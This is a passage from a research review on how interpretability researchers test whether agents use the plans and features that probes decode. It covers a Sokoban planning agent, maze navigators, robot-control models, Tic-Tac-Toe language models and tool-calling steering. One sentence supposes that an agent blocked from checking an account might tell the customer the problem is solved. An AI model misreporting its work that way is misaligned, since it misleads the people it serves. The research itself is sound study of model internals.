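| Box will next leave towards | never | never | right | right | never |

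Squares 2 and 4 look the same, but a box will leave only one of them. That difference depends on what the agent will do and isn't a property of any object on the board, so an attention profile has no entry for it. A saliency map might highlight square 4, but its brightness couldn't show whether the box will leave to the right or upwards. The labels also change as the agent moves. Once the agent has stepped onto square 2, that square's label becomes "never", unless the agent will return.

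Bush and colleagues chose variables that each describe a single square because a push affects only neighbouring squares and the network's memory has the same layout as the board. They also tested whether the agent stores a list of its next moves in order. Probes that read a layer's entire memory predicted the action one to ten steps ahead only slightly better than probes on the raw board, so the agent probably doesn't encode such a list linearly, and its plan seems to be organised by place instead of time.

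A poor choice of variable at this stage can undermine the rest of the test. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave groups of AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and the question that Bush and colleagues had studied, but not the findings. Chung had worked on the original study. On average, the groups recovered 75.8% of 11 findings, and they did better on probing than on causal edits. Simpler AI research systems recovered between 6% and 19%. Judging by their records, they seem to have chosen unsuitable variables early and made little progress after that. The original paper had been public for over a year, so some of its findings may have been in the models' training data.

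### Reading the plan

For each layer and variable, Bush and colleagues trained a linear probe that reads only the 32 numbers for one square. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw description of that square, such as "wall" or "empty". Each macro F1 score in the table is the average of the F1 scores they report for the five possible answers.

| What the probe reads | Agent's entry direction | Box's push direction |
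|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Raw square | 0.23 | 0.25 |

The baseline is weak because a probe that sees one empty square gets no information about the walls and boxes around it. When the probes could read a three-by-three block of squares, the baseline scores doubled to 0.46 and 0.52. The scores from the activations rose only slightly, to about 0.9 for the agent and 0.94 for boxes. This is good evidence that the network's activations at each square already contain information from elsewhere on the board.

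The researchers also trained new probes on copies of the agent saved at different points in training, and their scores rose quickly early on. That counts against the idea that the architecture alone produces the result. It isn't conclusive, because a barely trained agent moves erratically, which makes its future behavior hard to predict whatever it encodes.

The probes also predict moves well beyond the next one, so they can't simply be reading the move that the network is about to output. Taufeeque and colleagues' probe for box directions correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

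When Bush and colleagues drew the probe's predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes for boxes contained far fewer mistakes than the routes for the agent, which were mostly wrong in the parts where the agent walks between pushes. The researchers suggest that the agent mainly plans where the boxes will go and fits its own path to that plan.

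The plans also improve with extra computation. The researchers held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and applied the probes after each tick. Over those ticks, the decoded plans increasingly matched the agent's later behaviour.

A set of handmade levels helps explain what the extra ticks do. Each has a corridor with one target at the entrance, and a box and a second target at the far end. Another box stands next to the entrance target. Pushing it onto that target is the obvious first move, but this blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no extra steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, one for 6 squares, two for 10 and three for 14. In the longest corridors, the decoded path grew backwards from the far end, and the agent's first move changed once the path reached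 the entrance. This is what we would expect if the agent has to extend a route square by square before the route can affect its first move.

### Forcing the longer route

To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In 200 levels the routes were for the agent to reach the boxes, and in another 200 they were for one box to reach a target. Each set contained 25 original designs and their rotations and reflections. Without edits, the agent took the short route.

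At every step, the researchers added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations on the squares of the short route. They also added the weights for the direction leading along the long route to the activations on that route's first square, until the agent or the box had gone that way. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with randomly initialised probes, scaled to about the same size. The table gives average success rates over five trained and five random probes, with standard deviations for the random ones.

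| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained | Agent's route, random | Box's route, trained | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% (± 32.7) | 56.2% | 31.5% (± 13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% (± 36.8) | 72.7% | 30.9% (± 25.8) |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% (± 37.9) | 80.6% | 4.1% (± 5.4) |

The trained probes gave consistent results, with standard deviations of at most 2.4 points. The random probes varied far more, and at least one of them probably worked very well. For example, success rates of 95, 20, 10, 10 and 4% would give almost exactly the mean and spread in the bottom row for the agent's route.

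These levels have only two sensible solutions, so anything that keeps the agent off the short route tends to send it down the long one. A random vector could do this without representing "never" in the network, especially when researchers add it to every square of the short route at every step. The high success rates for the agent's route therefore overstate how precisely the edits controlled the plan. The best evidence comes from box routes in layer 3, where trained probes succeeded 80.6% of the time and random ones almost never did. In layer 1, trained probes have a much smaller advantage over random ones.

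Bush and colleagues also tried the edits without the "never" part. Success fell for both kinds of route, but much more for the agent's. Much of the success in the agent-route tests therefore came from marking squares to avoid, and less came from giving the agent a direction.

The decoded plans are some evidence that the edits did more than repel the agent. After four steps, the probes showed arrows along the whole long route, including squares that the researchers had not edited. The network had apparently extended the plan from the one square where they had set a direction.

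An edit that makes an agent play better is harder to explain as disruption. In a third set of 200 levels, similar to those with the corridors, the agent failed every time unless it had extra steps to think. The researchers edited either the corridor entrance, to show the agent entering it, or the first box, to show the box going out of the way. Both edits let the agent solve levels without the extra steps, but how well they worked depended on the layer. In layer 2, editing the agent's path worked well, but editing the box's path worked no better than random edits. In layer 3, editing the box's path was much more effective than editing the agent's. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between its plans in or just after layer 2, which would explain the pattern, but they did not test this directly.

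### Single edits on hard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues wanted a test that didn't depend on specially built levels, so they used about 3,400 hard levels from a standard collection. The collection's makers had selected these levels because well-trained DRC agents failed to solve them. The probes read all three layers at once, with 192 numbers for each square. Besides the directions for boxes and the agent, Taufeeque and colleagues probed for the box the agent would move next and the target it would fill next.

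The researchers made the smallest change to the activations that made the probe output the desired answer, and only at the square where the relevant box, target or agent was at the time. The average effect is the share of about 24,000 edits after which the agent acted as intended.

They noticed that the agent often did not follow an edit if the new direction would trap a box, for example against a wall it would later have to leave, so they added a best-case measure. For each of about 8,000 cases, they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without an obvious trap. We calculated the last column below from their averages. It gives the best-case rate we would expect if the three attempts were independent, which is 1 − (1 − *p*)³ for an average effect *p*.

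| Variable | Probe's F1 | Average effect | Best-case effect | Expected from three independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% | 87.0% |
| Agent direction | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% | 19.8% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% | 15.6% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% | 13.2% |

The best-case rates are close to what three independent attempts would produce if edits failed at random, so the rise from 49.3% to 82.5% doesn't by itself show that traps explain the failures. Comparing edits that lead into traps with edits that don't would be a better test. The average effect is also the fairer measure of how often a particular prediction came true.

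An effect of 49.3% is still large for an edit to one square on a hard level, where the rest of the memory still encodes the original plan. For the other three variables, the probes found far more than the edits could change. The probe for the next box scored slightly higher than the probe for the agent's direction, but editing the next box had a smaller effect. The next-box probe may be reading the next box from the planned box routes, in which case the network might not store "next box" as a separate quantity.

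### Why the results for the agent's direction differ

Taufeeque and colleagues describe their direction variables as the same as those of Bush and colleagues, but their variable for the agent is the direction in which it will *leave* a square. Bush and colleagues used the direction from which it will *enter*. The difference matters for decoding, since Bush and colleagues found that one-square probes read the exit direction moderately less well. The tests differed in other ways too:

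| | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | handmade, with two clear routes | hard levels from a standard collection |
| Squares edited | the short route and the start of the long one | the agent's current square |
| Edit | add the probe's weights | smallest change that reaches a target score |
| Success | the agent solves the level by the long route | the agent takes the intended direction |

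The choice of level probably explains a good deal. On a handmade level with one box and two equally good paths, Taufeeque and colleagues could make the agent follow whichever path they chose by editing its direction. But when a box has to go somewhere, its route already determines most of the agent's moves. An edited arrow for the agent then conflicts with the plan for the box, which the agent usually follows instead.

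The number of edited squares also matters. Bush and colleagues marked the entire short route as "never", and their success rate fell sharply without this step. Taufeeque and colleagues changed one square and left the old route in place on all the others. They suspect that this contradiction caused some of their failures.

They consider their own edit more precise and say they needed it to see any effect on hard levels. But precision with respect to a probe helps only if the probe reads the right activations. In a later study of the same network, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected its 96 channels one by one. A channel is one of the 32 numbers that each of the three layers keeps for every square. They found channels that become active on the squares where a box or the agent will move in a particular direction, and edited these channels directly. They again counted a success if the agent took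 any alternative action they aimed for.

| What they edited | Box movement | Agent movement |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, using probes | 82.5% | 20.7% |
| Channels, directly | 86.3% | 53.2% |

The comparison isn't exact, because the probe figures come from the earlier test on hard levels and the channel figures from a new sample of 10,000 moves, but the difference for agent movement is too large to dismiss. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes also gave weight to channels that were merely correlated with the plan. They add that even 53.2% is an underestimate, because the agent's channels matter only when it isn't pushing a box, and the measurement included moves when it was.

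Some other channels represent the next action, and editing them succeeded about 99% of the time. This is weaker evidence about planning than it appears, because these channels sit just before the output, so editing them is close to changing the move itself.

The 7% effect shows that one kind of edit, on one square, seldom changed the next move on hard levels. It doesn't show that the agent ignores its planned path. To conclude that a variable is unused, the researchers would also need to show that the edit had replaced the old value everywhere the network could read it, and that they had tested moments when the variable should matter. Neither team trained separate validation probes to measure completeness or selectivity. The later channel edits rule out the conclusion that the agent ignores its planned path.

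Nobody has tested a mix of the two designs, such as editing whole routes on hard levels or single squares on the handmade ones, so we can't say how much each difference contributed.

### Whether the agent searches

Both teams agreed that the agent has a plan and acts on it, but they disagreed about whether it finds the plan by searching. Bush and colleagues described a parallel search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In their examples, the network often planned a short route, dropped it when it turned out to be impossible, and replaced it with a longer one. If two boxes were heading for the same target, it redirected one of them. It also planned routes on boards where the researchers had removed the agent, and in several cases it changed its route after they added a wall. But the researchers picked these examples by hand, and most come from levels they designed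 to make plans easy to see.

Taufeeque and colleagues define search more strictly, as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. They tentatively concluded that the agent doesn't do this. A probe on a layer's whole memory explained at least 97.7% of the variation in the agent's estimate of future reward, but probes of individual squares found no sign of separate values for competing plans. The number of extra steps the agent needed on a level also didn't track the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

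Neither result is strong evidence against search. A probe can miss a value that the network stores in another form, and a network could search very differently from A*. The researchers rated their confidence as low.

The experiments showed that the agent delays acting, which gives its plans time to improve. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, which lowers its reward. These circles mostly occur in the first few steps, and making the agent stand still for the first six steps removed about 75% of the early circles. On hard levels, the decoded plan's F1 score rose by 0.96 points per step during circles, compared with 0.60 at similar times in other episodes. The agent could be using the delay to search or to refine a single plan.

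In a later, much more detailed study of the network's circuits, Taufeeque and colleagues classed 59 of the 96 channels as path channels, which hold planned movements. They tested this by erasing what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step and letting the network recompute those channels from the current picture. Doing this to the path channels lowered the number of solved levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. To compare groups of equal size, they repeated the test on 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the number of solved levels still fell by 41.3%.

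They then worked out from the connection weights how a plan develops:

1. The network marks possible moves next to boxes, targets and the agent.
2. At each tick, it extends these marks by a square or so, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. The connections favour going straight on over turning.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a route and erase it.
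4. Where two directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

The team tested two of these steps by intervening. On a level with two equally good routes, they deleted the connections through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, and both routes stayed active. On another level, they turned the negative values near a wall into positive ones, and the network kept a route that went straight through the wall. When they repeated the second edit in cases from 512 levels, it prevented the expected erasure 85.1% of the time in channels for distant moves and 48.9% of the time in channels for moves coming soon. The lower figure is unsurprising because negative values in those channels also have other functions, including the competition between directions.

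The account also predicts that very long routes will never connect, because the marks fade as a route grows longer. The agent does fail on zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 squares. The account suggests strengthening the weights that maintain and extend the plan, and when the researchers multiplied them by 1.2, the agent solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25.

By this point, Taufeeque and colleagues had moved much closer to Bush and colleagues' view. They describe the process as bidirectional planning with a form of backtracking, and treat the strength of a route's activations as a kind of value. They also call the agent a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that has itself learned to pursue a goal through internal reasoning.

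Whether this meets their earlier definition of search depends on what counts as a value. The network builds competing partial routes and keeps one, but the strength of a route doesn't correspond to the reward the agent would get by following it. In one test, the researchers started the network's memory with two unfinished routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing its last two squares. The agent chose the longer one, although every step costs reward. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one two, it chose the short one. Ordinarily the agent prefers short routes because they connect first, so it gets much of the benefit of comparing lengths without storing them. Someone who requires a search to compare predicted outcomes could accept every detail of this mechanism and still reasonably say that it isn't a search.

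The mechanism seems fairly robust, since Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and connections in four more networks trained from different random starting points. They still can't explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving its starting position by one square sometimes changes the plan. The network is also unusually easy to study. Its memory has the same layout as the board, and every interpretable feature that Taufeeque and colleagues found by training sparse autoencoders on it was already present in a single channel, usually at least as clearly.

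## Tests on navigation, robot and language-model agents

In the Sokoban experiments, Bush and colleagues checked whether the agent finished the level by the intended route, while Taufeeque and colleagues checked only its next move. Some studies of other agents use the first kind of measure and others use the second, and the two can give different results.

### The next action and the whole episode

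An agent's action changes what it observes next, so a single edit can affect every later step. The immediate effect of an edit leaves this out. It compares the edited and unedited networks on the same observation, with the same memory:

Δ(action) = π(*a*\* | *o*, do(*Z* = *z*′)) − π(*a*\* | *o*)

Here *a*\* is the action the researcher predicted. The episode effect compares complete runs:

Δ(outcome) = average *Y* with the edit − average *Y* without it

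*Y* could be success, the time taken, or the place where a robot puts an object down.

A small immediate effect can grow into a large episode effect. If an edit has a 5% chance of changing each action and an episode lasts 20 steps, about 64% of episodes will contain at least one changed action (1 − 0.95²⁰). In Sokoban, one wrong push can lose the level. But an agent that can correct its mistakes may still reach its goal, so even a large immediate effect may leave the success rate unchanged. Researchers should therefore report both the immediate effect and the episode effect.

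### Mazes

The navigation experiments in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* measured how long agents took to settle on a route. The agents moved through random mazes on a 10-by-10 grid and saw only a three-by-three window around them. Each agent went through the same maze repeatedly. Reaching the goal ended an episode and reset the agent's position but not its memory, so the agent could explore at first and then repeat a good route.

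To find the part of the memory related to the route, the researchers drew each route as a map whose values decreased with distance from the path. They looked for weighted sums of memory values that correlated most strongly with weighted sums of map values. In trained agents, the ten strongest pairs had correlations above 0.7. In a random network forced to choose the same actions, the correlations dropped sharply after the third pair.

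This was the part of the memory that, when copied from a solved run, cut the typical time from about 250 steps to 50. The size of the disturbance can't explain that result, because the advantage remained after an edit that randomised most of the memory but disappeared after one that randomised only a small part.

The result is weaker evidence about what the memory contains. The memory could hold the position of the goal, a map of the walls or a sequence of turns, since any of these would save time. A more specific test would start the agent with the memory of a different route and check whether it set off along that route.

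The timing of the edit also matters. When the researchers disturbed the position or memory of an agent that had already settled on a route, it soon returned to its usual cycle. An edit at that stage could change several moves without changing the outcome.

### Replaying one robot task during another

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text, then train it further on recorded robot demonstrations. One such model, OpenVLA, produces each action as seven tokens, each with 256 possible values. Others, such as pi-0.5 and GR00T, have a second network called an action expert, which uses information from the vision-language part to generate a short sequence of movements at once.

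In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded a robot-control model's activations during one task and inserted them at every step while the model attempted another task in a different scene. If the activations held an abstract goal, such as picking up a cup, the robot should look for the cup in the new scene, whereas if they held positions, the arm should go to where the cup had been in the first scene.

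The test used LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and compared the robot's movements with those for the instructed task and the inserted task. Leaving out near-ties, pi-0.5's movements were closer to those for the inserted task 99.6% of the time. The model completed the instructed task in only 2.6% of episodes. With random directions of the same size, the movements matched the inserted task only at chance level.

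The researchers repeated the test on a physical arm. The arm performed the inserted task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other, compared with 1 of 97 control trials. They then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording, and the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials.

Grant and colleagues conclude that pi-0.5 learns motor programs tied to fixed coordinates. The insertion experiment is weak evidence for this because they overwrote layers 16 and 17, the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, at every position that produces a movement. Almost no computation remains after that point, so the arm would largely repeat the recorded movements whatever the earlier layers represented. In the physical trials, they also reused the random noise from which the model generates its movements, which brings the edit even closer to replaying the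 recorded movements.

Without the insertion, the arm went to the displaced object, so the model can use an object's actual position. Tests that change the scene give better evidence that it often fails to do so. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark in which pi-0.5's success rate fell to 38% or lower when objects were moved slightly.

With inserted activations, two other models, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5, never completed the task they had been given, but their movements matched the inserted task only 52.1% and 57.0% of the time. An arm that followed neither task would probably score about 50%. The edit therefore stopped these models from doing the original task without reliably making them do the inserted one, so both measures are needed. The match also varied with where the activations were inserted. In SmolVLA, it was 78.6% for the action expert and 25.6% for the vision-language part, where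 the robot tended to stall.

### Instructions that have little effect

Grant and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the instruction without altering the network. The scene usually makes the goal clear in LIBERO's object tasks but leaves several goals possible in the goal tasks. The table gives success rates with the correct instruction and with an empty one.

| Model | Object tasks: correct | Object tasks: empty | Goal tasks: correct | Goal tasks: empty |
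|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| X-VLA | 100.0% | 60.0% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
| pi-0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |

OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, hardly needed the instruction when the scene made the goal clear. When pi-0.5 was told not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 episodes. Yet in every model that takes instructions, a linear probe on the late layers identified the type of prompt with over 99% accuracy.

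So a model can encode something about its instruction that barely affects what it does. But the probe only had to distinguish types of prompt, such as an empty one from an ordinary one, which is much easier than recovering the goal. The instruction also mattered a great deal in most other cases. Without one, Pi-0.5's success rate fell by about two thirds even on the object tasks, and SmolVLA's fell from 89.2% to zero. Some of these losses may come from the empty prompt being unfamiliar.

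A further edit gives better evidence that the models use the content of the instruction. The researchers left the prompt empty and edited the vision-language part at the positions where the instruction would be. This restored the choice of goal in four of the five models, while random edits and edits for the wrong task did not.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, tested which words in an instruction affect a model's predictions. They took 10,000 steps from recorded demonstrations and changed the instructions in five ways: using synonyms, using more general words, reversing directions such as "left" and "right", naming objects that weren't in the scene, and deleting the text. They then copied activations from the run with the original instruction into the run with the altered one, a layer at a time, and measured how this changed the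 model's error in predicting the demonstrated movement.

Reversed directions and empty instructions had large effects on both pi-0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Naming an absent object had little effect, and in GR00T the effect was about the same as that of using a synonym. An instruction to pick up a missing object has no correct response, so this result doesn't show that the models ignore nouns in general. Swapping the names of two visible objects would be a better test.

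The large effect of direction words is also hard to interpret. Wulff and Cangelosi always compared the output with the original demonstration, so a model that correctly followed a changed instruction and went right instead of left would have a larger error. They acknowledge that their results show influence, not correct understanding. They ran no complete episodes, so we don't know how often these changes would have made a robot fail.

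A comparison of attribution patching with activation copying found that saliency predicted use well in one robot model, GR00T, but poorly in another, pi-0.5. Attribution patching gives each layer a saliency score by multiplying the difference between two sets of activations by the gradient, without copying any activations. These scores had a correlation of 0.946 with the effects of copying in GR00T, but only 0.089 in pi-0.5. For reversed directions, the scores at four of pi-0.5's layers were close to zero, even though copying in the original activations there substantially reduced the error.

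### Features chosen by the timing of events

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) looked for features that matter at particular moments, such as when a gripper grasps or releases an object. They found key points in the arm's path and grouped similar ones into recurring events. They then ranked sparse autoencoder features by how closely changes in their activation matched the timing of those events.

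The researchers set highly ranked features to zero, one at a time, and let the robot attempt whole tasks. For comparison, they did the same with features that were highly active near events, features highly active throughout the task, and random features. The table gives average success rates.

| Where they edited | No edit | Event timing | Active near events | Active throughout | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
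| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| pi-0.5 vision-language part, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.7% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| pi-0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

Event timing clearly helped to find influential features in OpenVLA. Deleting the event features lowered performance by 19.2 points, compared with only 4.5 points for features that were active throughout, which are a more demanding control than random features.

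In the action expert, all three rankings identified features whose deletion almost always caused failure, so using timing gave no advantage. Deleting random features did much less damage, but those features were probably also less active, which would make deleting them a smaller change. In the vision-language part, deleting any single feature had little effect, perhaps because several features carry the same information.

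Deleting OpenVLA features selected for one task harmed other tasks about as much, which suggests that the features contribute to movement more generally. So even the OpenVLA result doesn't show that a feature represents a particular event.

Jin and colleagues also found that a small error can grow over an episode. When they replaced OpenVLA's activations at layer 16 with the autoencoder's approximation, which captured 99.9% of the variance, the success rate fell from 68% to zero. Small errors can shift OpenVLA's output from one of its 256 values to another. In failed runs, the robot usually came almost to a stop, and because the camera image then stayed the same, the model kept outputting no movement. When they edited features, the researchers therefore added back everything the autoencoder had failed to reproduce.

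An agent's behaviour can also change without affecting its success rate. Strengthening one feature in pi-0.5's action expert by 50% made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher on average, and strengthening another on a different task added 7.2 centimetres. The robot succeeded in all 50 of these trials, so the success rate did not reveal that the edits had changed its movement. One of the two features came from the random sample, not from the rankings.

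In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) had earlier selected OpenVLA units by meaning, choosing those whose output weights pointed towards words related to "fast" or "slow". They then held these units at a fixed value while the robot worked. Fixing the "fast" units made the arm move 27.7% farther on average than fixing the "slow" ones. The effect is modest but matches what the units seemed to represent.

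### Language models that choose moves

In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small language models to play Tic-Tac-Toe. For their causal test, they made 100 pairs of boards that differed in the position of one of the opponent's pieces and had different best moves. They ran the model on one board and replaced its activations at the answer position with those from the other board.

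Without an edit, the model chose the other board's best move in 10 of the 100 pairs, which was its ordinary error rate. Copying activations at layer 25 of 28 raised the count to 66. The same edit at layers 13, 17 and 21 did not change the model's behaviour.

As a control, Nagar and Tan copied activations from an unrelated board at layer 25, and that board's move transferred in only 12 of 100 cases. This rules out general disruption as the cause of the 66 changes, but the low number is puzzling, because if layer 25 simply held the chosen move, activations from any board should transfer that board's move. The last few layers may still check the move against the board in the prompt, which would make transfer more likely when the two boards are nearly identical.

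Editing at earlier layers had no effect, but the edit covered only the answer position, so later layers could still read the original board description elsewhere in the prompt. The result suggests that the decisive information reaches the answer position somewhere between layers 21 and 25. The earlier layers may still play a part in choosing the move.

Nagar and Tan also tested whether editing a model's representation of whose turn it was would change its move. Probes decoded the turn perfectly, and the models used different numbers for moves by X and by O. Yet adding the direction for the other player's turn never changed an X move into an O move or the reverse, at any of six layers or at any strength. Random directions of the same size did disrupt the output at extreme strengths, so edits of that size could affect the answer. Nagar and Tan conclude that this direction doesn't drive the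 move by itself. The models could still have used the turn, since the prompt still showed it.

These tests measured only the next move. The trained model also played 154 complete games without forfeiting any, but the researchers didn't edit its activations in those games. Tic-Tac-Toe would suit a test of edits during complete games, because a simple program can calculate whether a changed move turns a win into a draw or a loss.

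In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a larger model, gpt-oss-20b, which had to collect a key and unlock a door on a small grid. The model received the full grid at each step, reasoned in writing and chose a direction. In three examples, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction but still moved that way.

In one test, researchers tried to redirect a language-model agent by editing its written reasoning or its activations. When they replaced part of the reasoning with text from another decision, the agent's choice followed the new text. Editing the activations during the reasoning gave much less control over the action, even though probes could easily read the information that the edits targeted.

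One possible explanation is that the model can reread its written reasoning, which an activation edit leaves unchanged. Editing only the activations may therefore miss information stored in the text. Timing could also matter, because the model's preferred action typically became stable about halfway through its reasoning. A later edit would have to overturn a choice the model had already made.

### Language models that call tools

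A tool-using agent repeatedly decides whether to reply in text or call a program, such as a web search. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice in Qwen3-8B with pairs of coding requests that differed by one verb. The model called a tool when asked to "write" a function and replied in text when asked to "discuss" it. The researchers averaged the difference in activations at layer 24 over 300 pairs to get a vector. Adding or subtracting this vector reversed the choice on every held-out pair.

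That perfect result overstates how well the vector works, because they had kept only pairs in which the verb changed the model's choice. A better test used customer-service conversations from the benchmark τ²-Bench, with thousands of words of context and between 16 and 43 available tools. Using the same vector, Gong and colleagues edited 200 decisions of each kind:

| Edit | Choices reversed by the vector | Choices reversed by a random vector of equal size |
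|---|---|---|
| Subtract it where the model would call a tool | 36.7% | 1.5% |
| Add it where the model would reply in text | 70.0% | 0.0% |

The vector clearly affects the decision to call a tool in conversations very different from the ones used to find it. But it represents the choice itself, not the reasons for it, such as whether the model lacks some information.

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) comes closer to studying those reasons. It uses one probe for whether a task needs a tool and another for whether the model will call one, and reports that steering along the second could reverse the model's decisions. The researchers didn't steer along the first, arguing that no output faithfully shows whether a model internally judges a tool to be necessary. But the tool call would be a suitable output, because if the model decides by judging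 whether it needs a tool, changing that judgement should change how often it calls one.

Other studies have edited similar variables. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) describes a direction that moved the tool-call rate from nearly 0% to nearly 100% across five models. Holding the activations at a fixed value along that direction had a smaller effect than adding a vector. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), edits made eight models choose a different tool in 56 to 78% of held-out pairs. But at the last layer, raising the output score of the tool's name worked at least as well, so a successful edit there is weak evidence of how the model chose the tool.

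So far, few tests follow such an edit to the end of a task. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) describes earlier work on steering tool use as limited mostly to yes-or-no choices and swaps between two tools. It also describes controllers that use a model's activations to detect whether it needs a tool. According to the paper, their designers judged them by task performance and did not check what happened after the controllers redirected a decision.

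Gong and colleagues measured only the next decision in each conversation. An agent prevented from checking a customer's account might ask a question and check the account on its next turn, or it might tell the customer that the problem is solved. Either response would count as one suppressed tool call.

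## Deciding which features are used

The procedure gives four results for each feature: whether the agent attends to it, whether a probe finds it, whether the edit passed its checks, and whether the agent's behaviour changed as predicted. The table lists the conclusion for each of the most important combinations.

| Attended | Encoded | Edit passed its checks | Behaviour changed as predicted | Verdict | Possible case in Pong |
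|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes | used | gap between ball and paddle |
| yes | yes | yes | no | attended and encoded, no use detected | displayed score |
| little | yes | yes | yes | used though little attended | ball's landing point |
| either | yes | no | either | undecided | ball's vertical velocity |

The gap between the ball and the paddle has no saliency score of its own, so "attended" here means that the ball and the paddle both score highly. Suppose a probe finds the gap at one layer, and lowering it there from +3 to −3 makes the agent switch from moving up to moving down far more often than control edits do. Then the agent uses the gap, at least at that layer and on frames like those tested.

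The displayed score is bright and easy to decode. If changing the agent's internal value for it from 2 to 15 does not affect the agent's moves, the researcher has found no evidence that the agent uses the score. This does not show that the score is unused, because the edit may have missed a second copy of the value or the few frames where the score matters.

The agent studied by Greydanus and colleagues had almost no saliency on an approaching ball. The third verdict would fit this agent if changing a remembered landing point redirected its paddle. The agent showed the reverse pattern after it hit a shot that the opponent couldn't return, when saliency centred entirely on the ball although neither paddle could affect the point any more.

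Low saliency is therefore a poor reason to skip an edit. *reward-lens* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in reward models, networks that score a language model's answers. In one example, the last layers contributed most to the score, but replacing their activations had almost no effect. Replacing activations in the first layers had the largest effect.

If an edit to the ball's velocity also changes the ball's height, the edit has failed its checks, and the researcher can't tell if the agent uses velocity, whether or not the paddle moved. The same applies if no probe finds the feature, since there is nothing to edit.

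*Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* gives a reason not to stop after the first two readings, although doing so would save a lot of work. In that study, an AI agent predicted whether a given change to a prompt would change a language model's behaviour. Its predictions were no better with any of three tools for reading the model's activations than with the transcript alone. The tools' output usually described both the feature and the behaviour, but almost never showed whether one caused the other. Most of the behaviours were simple, so the tools might help more with behaviour that is harder to test from outside.

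### Backup pathways

An edit to one component can fail to change behaviour because another component takes over. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes a case in GPT-2 Small. In sentences where John gives something to Mary, three attention heads, units that move information between words, copy the recipient's name to the output. Removing all three lowered the model's preference for the correct name by only 5%, because other heads began copying the name.

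In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer then contributed more to the model's top-ranked word, and some late layers that normally suppress that word suppressed it less. In the middle layers, these changes made up for about 70% of the drop in the word's score, so a component that contributed 1.0 to the score would seem to contribute only 0.3.

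Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads in several model families. Later components often compensated, but the amount varied widely from word to word and sometimes exceeded the loss. Some of the recovery didn't involve a backup at all. Language models divide their final activations by a measure of overall size, and removing a component usually makes that size smaller, which scales up everything that remains. If *ℓ* is a word's original score, Δ is the change in the head's own contribution and *r* is the old size divided by the new one, then

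change in score = (*r* − 1) · *ℓ* + *r* · Δ

With *ℓ* = 15, Δ = −0.5 and *r* = 1.02, the score falls by only 0.21 instead of the expected 0.5, even though no other component has compensated for the edit. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding edits that set activations to zero, because these edits can change the overall size the most.

Layers can also counteract each other in unedited models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven families of language models, layers partly reverse what the previous layer added. The reversal grows with the size of the earlier contribution, so the next layer might cancel part of an edit. A researcher can check for this by running a validation probe a layer or two after the edit.

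We know less about backup pathways in game-playing agents, but the Sokoban agent's ability to recover from an imposed bad plan suggests they may have something similar.

### Removing, restoring and editing in pairs

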